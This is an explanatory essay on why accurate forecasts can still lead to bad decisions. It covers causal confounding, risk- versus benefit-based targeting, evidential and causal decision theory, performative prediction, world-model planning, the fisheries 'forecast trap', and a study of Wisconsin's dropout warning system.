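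Bertsimas and Kallus also point out that a wrong model can still lead a manager to a good decision. In another version of their example, the predictive approach predicts twice as many sales at $28 as the shop would make, but $28 is still the better price. They prove limits on how much a seller can lose by setting prices this way under certain conditions, and when they tested the approach on real loan offers, the results were mixed. In some settings they could not distinguish its interest rates from the best ones. In others its rates were clearly worse, and a method that accounted for how the lender had set past rates recovered between 36% and 70% of the lost profit. So confounding (a hidden common cause) does not always lead to a bad decision, though it did in the town example because it made the worse of the two options look better.

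### Umbrellas and rain dances

For some decisions, a forecast may be enough. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare a policymaker facing a drought who is considering paying for a rain dance with another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs to know only how likely rain is. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that economists have concentrated on problems like the rain dance and neglected those like the umbrella, although the latter are common and machine learning is well suited to them.

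If x is the action, Y the outcome and π(x,Y) the payoff, then

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂x)

The term ∂π/∂x is the action's value for a given outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot in the rain and nothing in the sun, so finding its value requires predicting Y. The term with ∂Y/∂x is the value of the action's effect on the outcome, and finding it requires knowledge of causes. Umbrellas don't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂x is zero. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂x is zero because its only use is to bring rain.

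Their real example is hip and knee replacement, which about 500,000 people a year receive under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues used insurance claims from before the operation to predict who would die between one and twelve months after it. They fitted the model on 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. Only 4.2% of all patients died in that period, but about 44% of the 1% at highest predicted risk did. (The text of the paper gives 56%, but its table gives 43.5%, which agrees with the other figures.)

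They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients of typical risk. This would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people more likely to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived, nearly four in five of those made to wait. We can't tell from the model's predictions whether the benefits justify those delays.

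Even this example depends on some knowledge of causes. Doctors already knew that a new joint improves the rest of a patient's life. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. To test whether the frailest patients might benefit most from surgery, they also looked at earlier visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections, and found that these did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This is reasonable evidence about benefit, which a death forecast doesn't provide. The model's records of what happens after surgery also come only from patients who had it. If surgeons had turned down some of the patients who receive surgery only in the simulation, because they looked too ill in ways the claims don't record, the simulation would overstate the gain.

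An umbrella decision still relies on the causal knowledge that umbrellas keep off the rain, but people have that knowledge before they look at the data. A real decision is purely of this kind if the action can't change the outcome the model forecasts, people already know what the action is worth under each outcome, and past decisions haven't distorted the records of the outcome.

A forecast of high water meets these conditions if the town knows how well its gate works, but a forecast of damage doesn't, because the gate changes the damage and the record of past damage reflects the operator's habits. Suppose the town has a barometer that falls before high water. The operator usually opened the gate in those weeks, so a model that predicts damage from the barometer will estimate the risk that remained after he had halved it. The town would do better to ask for a forecast of the river and work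 out the damage itself.

In the 1990s, researchers who trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. Doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the models to decide whom to send home would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

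Past decisions can also hide outcomes altogether. Jailing a defendant before trial resembles taking an umbrella, since a defendant in jail can't miss the court date by staying away. But nobody finds out whether that defendant would have come to court if released, so the records of what happens after release cover only the people whom earlier judges released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who are among the best-known advocates of machine prediction for these decisions, say in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the value of such prediction depends partly on "constructing unbiased decision counterfactuals".

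Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, describe another way past decisions can mislead. A model trained on older records will overestimate a risk that an organisation has since adopted measures to reduce. Koepke and Robinson called such forecasts "zombie predictions" in their 2018 work on bail reform. Raji and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome separately under each available action, because those predictions can remain valid when an organisation changes how often it takes each action.

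A forecast may also fail to help because several actions are possible. Suppose students return for a second year of college only if they have time to study and have mastered calculus. Out of a hundred students, 64 have both, 16 lack only the time, 16 lack only the calculus and four lack both. The college can give each student either tutoring or money, which lets them work fewer hours at a job. Either one costs half of what keeping a student is worth to the college.

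A perfect forecast identifies the 36 students who will leave, but not why. Tutoring all 36 would keep 16 of them but cost as much as keeping 18 is worth, so the college does better to do nothing, and the forecast is worthless to it. Asking students whether a job takes up their study time is only 84% accurate at predicting who will leave. But giving money to the 20 who say yes would keep 16 of them and cost only as much as keeping ten is worth. The college can tell from the answers which action to take, as the town can from the lamp on its faulty winch.

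This is a version of an example by Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*. They prove, for a class of yes-or-no models, that predicting the outcome is never the best guide to action unless a single action is decisive, as an umbrella is against rain. Money may be close to decisive in a Los Angeles County programme that uses a model to predict who is about to become homeless so that the county can offer them money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* treats prediction as sufficient there if the money is so effective that differences between recipients hardly matter. The county can't find out whether it is that effective by checking the accuracy of the forecasts, because accuracy doesn't measure what the money causes.

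### Highest risk or greatest benefit

Organisations that can't help everyone often help the people at highest risk. Suppose the town has enough sandbags for one of two streets, each with 100 houses. In the next big flood, water will enter 90 houses on Quay Street without sandbags and 85 with them. On Mill Lane it will enter 40 without sandbags and 10 with them. If the town goes by risk, it will send the sandbags to Quay Street and save 5 houses, when it could have saved 30 on Mill Lane. A perfect forecast of which houses would flood without sandbags would not correct this mistake.

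Let Y(0) be the harm to someone without help, Y(1) the harm with help, and X what the organisation knows about the person. Then the two rules are

by risk: help if E[Y(0) | X] > t

by benefit: help if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

where the threshold t depends on how much help is available. For a fixed amount of help, the benefit rule prevents the most harm. The risk rule matches it if the people at highest risk also gain the most, which is plausible in many cases, but a risk model provides no evidence of it. Liu and colleagues discuss a US programme that required people to attend employment services if a model predicted that they would claim unemployment benefits for a long time. Dan Black and colleagues had found in 2003 that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

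The benefit rule has a serious practical disadvantage. Records from before a programme started show how much harm people suffer without help, but nobody ever sees the same person both with and without help. An organisation has to estimate the difference by comparing people, so it needs either an experiment or records that meet the conditions for estimating a causal effect. Even then, the estimates for particular kinds of people are often poor.

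Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the rules on data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In four of the five, people at higher risk appeared to gain more on average, though the estimates were very uncertain. When the researchers estimated benefits from the information recorded about each person, the benefit rule had a statistically significant advantage over the risk rule only in the class-size trial.

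Sharma and Wilder then simulated a planner with much better estimates by letting the benefit rule use people's actual outcomes. The benefit rule then did significantly better than the risk rule in all five trials. It usually still did at least as well when they selectively removed data to imitate a hidden common cause. In most of the cases where the benefit rule worked, a policymaker would have preferred the risk rule only if they cared at least 4.5 times as much about someone at the 75th percentile of risk as about someone at the 25th. No real planner can see outcomes in advance, so these results show what better estimates might achieve, and the advantage in practice is probably smaller. For now, an organisation with ordinary data may do no worse by using the risk rule.

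The town may also prefer to allocate help by risk for moral reasons. The residents of Quay Street might be the poorest in town, and the town might think it owes them help first even if the sandbags do them little good. Both papers on bridging prediction and intervention accept such reasons but ask organisations to state them openly. Raji and colleagues warn that an organisation that adopts an existing risk tool can make this choice without discussing it. They also suggest looking for a better kind of help when the present one does little for the worst off. For Quay Street, that might mean moving people and furniture out before the flood.

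### What an act is a sign of

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether people should ever choose an act because of what it is a sign of. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them:

V(a) = Σ P(y | a) u(a,y)

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early version in 1978, which replaces P(y | a) with the probability that y would happen if one did a. In David Lewis's version of 1981, the agent considers every hypothesis K about how the things she cares about depend on what she does. She weights each hypothesis by how probable it is, without treating her own act as evidence about it:

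U(a) = Σ P(K) u(a,K)

In the gate example, the hypotheses are that the river is high and that it is low. Replacing P(K | a) with P(K) is the same change of weights that turned 35% into 10%. Lewis thought evidential decision theory recommended an irrational policy of "managing the news".

The standard example against the evidential theory comes from a real controversy. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smokers might get lung cancer more often because the same genes caused both the smoking and the cancer. He was wrong about cigarettes, but philosophers imagine a world in which he was right. In that world, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, that it always leads to cancer, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Cancer then strikes 69% of smokers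 and 2.7% of non-smokers. Someone who would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to do it. If she gains 1 from smoking and loses 100 from cancer, the two theories seem to give her the following values:

| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | −68.2 | −2.7 |
| Causal | −19 | −20 |

Evidential decision theory seems to imply that she shouldn't smoke. But she either has the lesion or doesn't, and giving up a pleasure won't remove it, so most philosophers think she should smoke.

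Defenders of the evidential theory reply that this misapplies it. Their best-known argument is the "tickle" defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and she can notice whether she wants to. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel an urge to smoke, as do 10% of the others. If she feels the urge, her probability of having the lesion is already 69%, and lighting a cigarette doesn't raise it further. The evidential values are then −68.2 for smoking and −69.2 for not smoking, so she should smoke according to both theories.

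The gate operator can reason in the same way. He knows that he is about to open the gate because he has seen high water, and given high water, damage is half as likely with the gate open. A town council that has only the log would open the gate because of a vote, not because it had seen the river, so its decision would be no evidence of high water. The probabilities in evidential decision theory are the agent's own, given everything she knows, and needn't match a frequency from other people's behaviour. So neither theory recommends welding the gate shut. The smoker can use the urge to account for whatever led to the action, just as a statistician reading the log could use a column of river heights.

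The tickle defence works only for people who know their own motives well. Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to people who don't. The lesion might act on the last stages of someone's reasoning without producing any urge beforehand, and her choice would still be evidence about whether she has the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor who decided whether to fill the million-dollar box may predict your choice correctly however well you know your own desires.

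Arif Ahmed also defends the evidential theory in Newcomb's problem, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He thinks you should leave the thousand, because people who do so nearly always get a million. Causal decision theorists answer that the million was either there or not before the choice, and that the predictor chose to reward irrational people.

Ahmed also gives a counterexample to the causal theory. Suppose you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do, and you must take one of two bets on the statement "the past determined that I would take Bet B".

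| | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet B | win $1 | lose $10 |

You cannot influence the past, and Bet A pays $9 more whatever the past was, so causal decision theory seems to recommend Bet A. But for anyone who takes Bet A, the statement is certain to be false and they lose a dollar, while anyone who takes Bet B wins one. Some causal decision theorists reply that if you are certain your choice is already determined, it is unclear what it means to have two options. Others have modified the theory so that it recommends Bet B.

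## When acting on a forecast changes the conditions it was scored under

A forecaster earns a score under particular conditions, and a policy based on the forecasts can change them. This can happen even to a town that keeps complete records and knows exactly what its gate does. People may respond to the forecast and change the outcome, or the policy may lead to situations that the test data didn't cover, where the model's predictions could be badly wrong.

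### Can a public forecast come true?

Researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes the outcomes it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such effects made reliable economic forecasts impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon separately. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which can't affect anything, from public ones, which can.

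Suppose that high water is on its way and volunteers can protect the town's high street with a wall of sandbags. The chance of damage is 80% if nobody helps and 20% if everybody does. The share of residents who help equals the chance of damage that the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces p, the actual chance is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

A forecast of an 80% chance of damage would be accurate if the forecaster kept it private. If the forecaster announces it, 80% of residents turn out and the chance of damage drops to 32%. An announcement of 50% would be accurate, because half the residents would turn out and the chance of damage would be 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

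Every continuous response R has at least one forecast p for which R(p) = p. When p is 0, R(p) − p can't be negative, because R(0) is a probability. When p is 1, it can't be positive. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. Simon used this argument for elections, where a published forecast may attract voters to the leader or to the underdog.

The argument fails if people's responses jump. Suppose everybody helps build the wall if the forecaster announces a 50% or higher chance of damage, nobody helps otherwise, and damage is now certain without the wall and impossible with it. Then no announcement comes true. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think real social responses are so rarely continuous that the 1954 result hardly ever applies.

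*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can handle jumps by randomising. Here the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 51%. The average announcement is then 50%, and damage follows half the time. This forecast passes any test that treats nearly equal announcements nearly alike. But a resident who keeps a tally will find that damage follows every 49% and never follows a 51%, so the forecast is valid only according to a chosen set of tests. Within that limit the result is strong, because Perdomo also gives an efficient way to find such forecasts without knowing how people will respond.

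### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the models governments used to compare economic policies. Economists estimated these models from past data. Lucas argued that the estimates depended partly on what people had expected, and that their expectations would change under a different policy.

One of his examples was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. Inflation has averaged 2%, so people expect 2%, and in years when it reached 4%, unemployment was 4%. A government that sees this record may decide to have 4% inflation every year. Once people expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the government has higher inflation with no lasting fall in unemployment.

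This problem differs from a hidden common cause because randomizing past policy wouldn't solve it. If the government had chosen past inflation rates by coin toss, its records would still show only the effect of unexpected inflation. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. Such a model also needs a theory of how people form expectations, and that theory may be wrong.

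Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, where the relationship between interest rates and the amount of money had broken down soon after the authorities began to rely on it. Goodhart's law is better known in a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Her wording suggests people gaming a target, as when loan applicants rearrange their finances to improve a credit score, but Goodhart's own version doesn't require anyone to cheat.

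Using a model can also make it more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's finding that the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law. Researchers in this field look for models that work well on the data their own use produces.

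### Stable forecasts and good ones

When a model in use becomes inaccurate, engineers usually retrain it on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when this works in the paper that gave the field its name, *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces:

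θ_stable minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better once it was in use itself:

θ_optimal minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The first definition compares all models on the same data. The second compares each model on the data that it would produce.

If retraining settles down, it settles on a stable model. Suppose the town has many similar floods and the sandbag forecaster always announces the rate of damage that followed the previous announcement. The announcements go from 80% to 32%, then 61%, 44% and 54%, and they get closer and closer to 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

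ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to a change in the data or the model. For a single probability scored by its squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than one, meaning that the outcome has to move by less than the forecast does. In the sandbag example, ε is 0.6, so each announcement is 40% closer to the stable value than the one before. If the residents' response jumps at 50%, retraining alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

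A stable model is nearly optimal if the feedback is weak. The distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. With stronger feedback they can differ widely, as in this example adapted from the same paper. A town market has a 70% chance of drawing a big crowd on dry days and a 30% chance on wet days. But people like to go where they expect others to go, so announcing a forecast above 50% raises the chance, and announcing one below 50% lowers it, by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%. Retraining leads to forecasts of 76.7% for dry days and 23.3% for wet ones. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.179.

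The optimal forecasts are 90% for dry days and 10% for wet ones. Big crowds then come on 80% of dry days and 20% of wet ones, so the forecasts are overconfident by ten points. Their average squared error is still only 0.170, because they have made the crowds more predictable. The forecaster couldn't have discovered that these forecasts were optimal from the data at the stable point, where they would have scored 0.197. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. They call the two ways of reducing the loss *learning*, which means fitting the present data better, and *steering*, which means changing the data so that it is easier to predict.

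A stable forecast can even be the worst one available. Suppose depositors are so nervous that the chance of a run on the town's bank equals whatever chance a respected forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 50% every month, there will be a run in half of all months. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, and retraining would leave it unchanged. But it doesn't help the bank tell which months will have a run, and its average squared error of 0.25 is the highest possible for any announcement. If the forecaster announced 0%, there would be no runs and no errors. Perdomo proves the general result that a forecast can pass every test of calibration, explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest loss possible.

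In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin raise a similar objection using the pneumonia patients who were sent to intensive care because they had asthma. Suppose doctors choose treatment based on the model's forecast of risk. If the model predicts a low risk for asthma patients, doctors send them home and more die than predicted. If it predicts a high risk, doctors treat them intensively and fewer die than predicted. Only a middling forecast that led to middling care could come true, and nobody would want that care for these patients.

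### Models that stay accurate by doing harm

Accuracy after a model comes into use can be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model on past patients' records to predict survival, then treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though radiotherapy helps them more.

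Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone, half of its patients have each kind of tumour, and their chances of surviving six months are:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Under the new policy, overall survival falls from 55% to 45%, but the model's AUC, a standard measure of accuracy in medicine, rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises because the hospital has made the worse-off group even worse off.

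A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new model will predict 20%. It will be calibrated and stable, and it will seem to confirm that these patients were hardly worth treating.

A model's AUC can fall because acting on its predictions helped patients. If a clinic starts giving a preventive drug to the people at highest risk of a heart attack and the drug works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the model ranks people less well. Withdrawing the model for this reason would be a mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze changes in AUC in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. Even there, the same rise in AUC can mean harm or benefit,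 depending on whom the hospital used to treat and whether the predicted outcome is a good one.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, each group's survival rate stays the same. So for each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or it makes no difference to survival. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

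That conclusion is too broad, because unchanged calibration is a sign of failure only if the action was meant to change the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital withdrew radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, the model would stay calibrated and these patients would avoid the side effects of a treatment that wasn't helping them. The river forecaster also stays calibrated, because the gate doesn't affect high water, and the forecasts still save the town 4.3 a week.

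### When the stake moves the price

A trader can spoil a good forecast by staking too much on it. Suppose he knows that a share is worth e more than its present price, but buying q shares raises the price he pays for all of them by kq. His profit is

q(e − kq)

This is largest when he buys e/2k shares. At e/k shares it is zero, and beyond that he loses money. If e is $1 and each thousand shares adds ten cents to the price, his results are:

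| Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $900 |
| 5,000 | $0.50 | $2,500 |
| 10,000 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 20,000 | $2.00 | −$20,000 |

The forecast is equally accurate in every row. If the trader had tested it on past prices, he would have measured his edge in a market without his own purchases. In real markets, doubling an order usually less than doubles the price increase it causes, but a large enough order still eliminates his edge.

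A forecast also becomes less profitable when other people act on it. If three traders each buy the 5,000 shares that would be best for one trader alone, their combined buying raises the price by $1.50 and each loses $2,500. For the same reason, Kelly's result that a gambler's capital doubles once per bit of information holds only while the gambler's bets are too small to move the odds.

### Plans that leave the data behind

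A policy can also go beyond the conditions its forecasts were tested under when nobody reacts to it. Many robots now plan with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The planner tries out many sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much worse this plan can be than the best possible one.

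Let D̂(u) be the predicted cost of plan u and D(u) its true cost. Call the planner's choice û and the best candidate u*. Let g be the largest difference between predicted and true cost for any candidate plan. Then

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The first and last steps hold because no prediction is wrong by more than g. The middle step holds because û has the lowest predicted cost. The planner's regret, D(û) − D(u*), is therefore at most 2g, and it can reach 2g. For example, if the best plan costs 10, another costs 20, and the model predicts 15 for both, then g is 5 and a planner that picks the worse plan has a regret of 10.

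The average prediction error provides no such limit. A delivery firm's model might predict the duration of every past trip to the minute, though none of the firm's drivers ever drove through the river. If the model predicts a five-minute journey by that route, the planner will choose it because it looks fastest, and the firm will lose a van even though the model's average error on past trips is zero.

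If no situation comes up more than w times as often in planning as in the records, the model's average squared error in planning is at most w times its average squared error on the records. This limit doesn't apply when planning reaches a situation that is missing from the records, because no finite w then exists.

Planners also tend to choose plans whose costs the model has underestimated. Suppose a thousand plans all cost 10 and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 6.8. This does no harm if the plans are equally good, but if some are much worse, the planner may choose one of those because the model underestimated its cost.

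You et al. tested their argument with simulated robots on two tasks, pushing an object into place and moving between two rooms. They trained three models for the pushing task identically except for the random starting point. The models' prediction losses on held-out data were close, ranging from 0.0089 to 0.0103, but their success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between prediction loss and success was 0.024, which is close to zero. The correlation with success was 0.62 for a score that measured how well the models predicted the situations the planner actually reached.

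In a single training run, the version with the lowest prediction loss succeeded 90% of the time, while the version saved one round earlier succeeded 98% of the time. Training models to predict several steps ahead, not just one, raised average success on the pushing task from 84.7% to 91.3% but made almost no difference on the other task.

Three runs per setting are too few for firm conclusions, and You and colleagues note that one weak run accounts for part of the improvement. They also report that choosing models by the better-correlated score did no better than choosing them by their success rates. The experiments are good evidence that low prediction loss doesn't guarantee success, but they don't provide a reliable substitute for testing the planner.

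The theorem shows that agreement between predicted and true costs is sufficient for good control, not that it is necessary, although You and colleagues call it the "sole objective" for control. A model can forecast costs very badly and still be an excellent guide to action. For example, a model that overestimates every plan's cost by 100 has a g of 100 but no regret, because it still ranks the plans correctly.

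### The forecast trap

Boettiger found this in simulated fisheries. In the more complicated of his two examples, a manager wants to catch herring and striped bass while conserving cormorants. One model forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, but the best policy according to that model achieved only 38% of the possible benefit. Another model made much worse forecasts but led to a nearly perfect policy.

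The simpler example has a single fish stock, and the equations in an earlier draft, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), show what goes wrong. If Y is the stock left after fishing, its growth by the next year is

- in reality: 0.002Y⁴(1 − Y/10)
- in Model 1: 2Y(1 − Y/16)
- in Model 2: 0.5Y(1 − Y/10)

If we ignore random variation and a small discount on future catches, the best policy is to leave the stock at the size where it grows the most and catch that growth each year.

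| Stock left | True growth | Growth in Model 1 | Growth in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 6.88 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.64 | 8.00 | 0.80 |

Model 2 makes far better forecasts than Model 1, both with and without fishing. But Model 1 correctly puts the greatest growth at a stock of 8, while Model 2 puts it at 5. A manager who trusts Model 2 therefore leaves a stock of 5 and catches about 0.63 a year. If he trusted Model 1, he would expect far too large a catch, but he would leave a stock of 8 and catch 1.64 a year.

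The first manager has little reason to suspect a mistake. Model 2 predicts that his stock of 5 will grow to 6.25, and it grows to about 5.63, which is within the model's margin of error. He may eventually notice that the stock keeps falling short of the predictions. But Model 1's prediction of 11.9 is much further off, so comparing the two will only increase his confidence in Model 2.

Learning from experience made a manager's results worse in Boettiger's simulations. The manager began with 99% confidence in Model 1 and updated that confidence each year. After a single observation, he was almost certain of Model 2. Boettiger puts the value of this learning at −58% of what Model 1 alone would have earned, and at −32% when the manager had 42 models to choose from. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem about free information, since the manager did expect to gain. He was wrong because none of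 the models he considered was true.

Boettiger attributes the trap to non-uniqueness. Many growth curves peak at 8, so a model can be wrong about nearly everything else and still lead to the right policy. Many other curves forecast well but don't peak there. According to the earlier draft, the trap is possible, but not inevitable, whenever the true model is missing from the candidates and other models can share its best policy.

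Non-uniqueness therefore explains why a good forecast score can't guarantee a good policy, but not why the better forecaster gave the worse policy in this case. That depends on where the models' errors happened to fall, because a forecast score counts errors at every stock size that occurs, while the policy depends only on where growth peaks. Boettiger says his examples can't show how common the trap is in practice. He expects it more often where systems are complex, managers can observe only part of them and few actions are available, as in most real fisheries.

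### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to be pessimistic about unfamiliar plans. Suppose the planner adds a penalty b(u) to the predicted cost of each plan, and that the penalty is always at least as large as the model's error for that plan. If û is now the plan with the lowest total, then

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + b(û) ≤ D̂(u*) + b(u*) ≤ D(u*) + 2b(u*)

The regret now depends on how uncertain the planner is about the best plan rather than on the worst prediction for any plan. The delivery firm keeps its van if the penalty for driving through the river is large enough. You et al. suggest a penalty that grows with a plan's distance from the training data, though their main experiments test a different remedy.

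Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, because it can't be calculated from errors that haven't been observed. Pessimism can also rule out good plans. A manager who has always kept his fish stock near 5 has no records for a stock of 8, so a penalty on unfamiliar stock sizes would keep him in the trap. Boettiger recommends the opposite, trying something the manager wouldn't choose using any of the models. Under the true growth curve, three years without fishing would raise the stock from 5 to about 7.8. It would then be growing by 1.6 a year where Model 2 predicts 0.9, which would give the manager good evidence against the model. But he would have given up three years' catch without knowing beforehand that it would be worthwhile, and Boettiger doesn't think such experiments are always a good idea.

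If people respond to the forecasts, a forecaster can try to model the response. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) identifies conditions under which the loss of a model in use is a convex function of its parameters, so that an algorithm can search directly for the optimal model instead of a stable one. But the forecaster can learn how people respond only by announcing different forecasts and observing the results, and some of those forecasts will be bad. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions of a model as well as the latest one, though the stable model it converges to may still be a bad one.

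A forecaster who knows how people respond to forecasts may also be tempted to steer them. If the town's forecaster always announces a 100% chance of damage, everyone helps with the sandbags and the chance falls to 20%, the lowest possible. But residents will notice that no damage follows four out of five of these warnings, and fewer of them will help next time. Zezulka and Genin expect officials to react the same way if they discover that analysts have been adjusting risk scores to influence them. Using a model of people's responses to steer them therefore makes the model out of date.

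Like Raji and colleagues, Zezulka and Genin would rather have forecasters predict what will happen under each course of action. The town's forecaster could announce that the chance of damage is 80% if nobody helps and 20% if everybody does. Both statements stay true whatever the residents decide, and nobody has to mislead them. But the forecaster needs to know how much sandbags reduce damage, which a record of past floods may not show. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* goes further, arguing that no method will solve the problem permanently, so institutions that use such models have to keep dealing with their effects.

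The remaining remedy is to look for a policy that does reasonably well under a set of models instead of choosing one of them. In the fishery, a manager who can't decide between Model 1 and Model 2 could leave a stock of about 6.2. Each model would then predict a catch of about 95% of its own maximum. The actual catch would be about 67% of the true maximum, because neither model has the true growth curve. That is much better than the 38% he would get by trusting the better forecaster, but much less than either model predicted.

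## What happened when predictions were acted on

Schools, courts, hospitals and governments have acted on statistical forecasts, but few have checked whether anyone ended up better off. According to Raji and colleagues, there is slim or inconsistent evidence that automated predictions about individuals improve social outcomes. The better studies directly test whether acting on forecasts has the expected benefits, by comparing people whose cases a forecast influenced with similar people whose cases it didn't.

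### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Its models used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores and family income, and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. School counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new high-school students to look at first.

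Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared forecasts for about 215,000 students with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the students predicted to be low-risk did, compared with 83% of those predicted to be moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those predicted to be high-risk. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.80.

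The predicted probabilities of graduating were too low, but students with higher scores graduated more often. Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration benign because schools only needed to rank students correctly. But the size of the error differed between groups. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach these White students before non-White students who were just as likely to drop out.

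To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design. They compared students just above and just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk, a score of about 0.755. A student at 0.754 is practically the same as one at 0.756, but only the student at 0.754 is in the group that the department advised schools to prioritize. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause.

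The high-risk label appeared to raise a student's chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large effect, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points. For the moderate-risk label, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

These results are consistent with both no effect and a large benefit from the labels, so they don't prove that the system failed. They also apply only to students near the lines. A student with a score of 0.3 may have gained more or less from the label than those students did.

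The department never told schools what to do about a high score, and Liu and colleagues point out that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Even a precise estimate of zero could therefore have meant either that schools ignored the labels or that they gave the right students help that didn't work.

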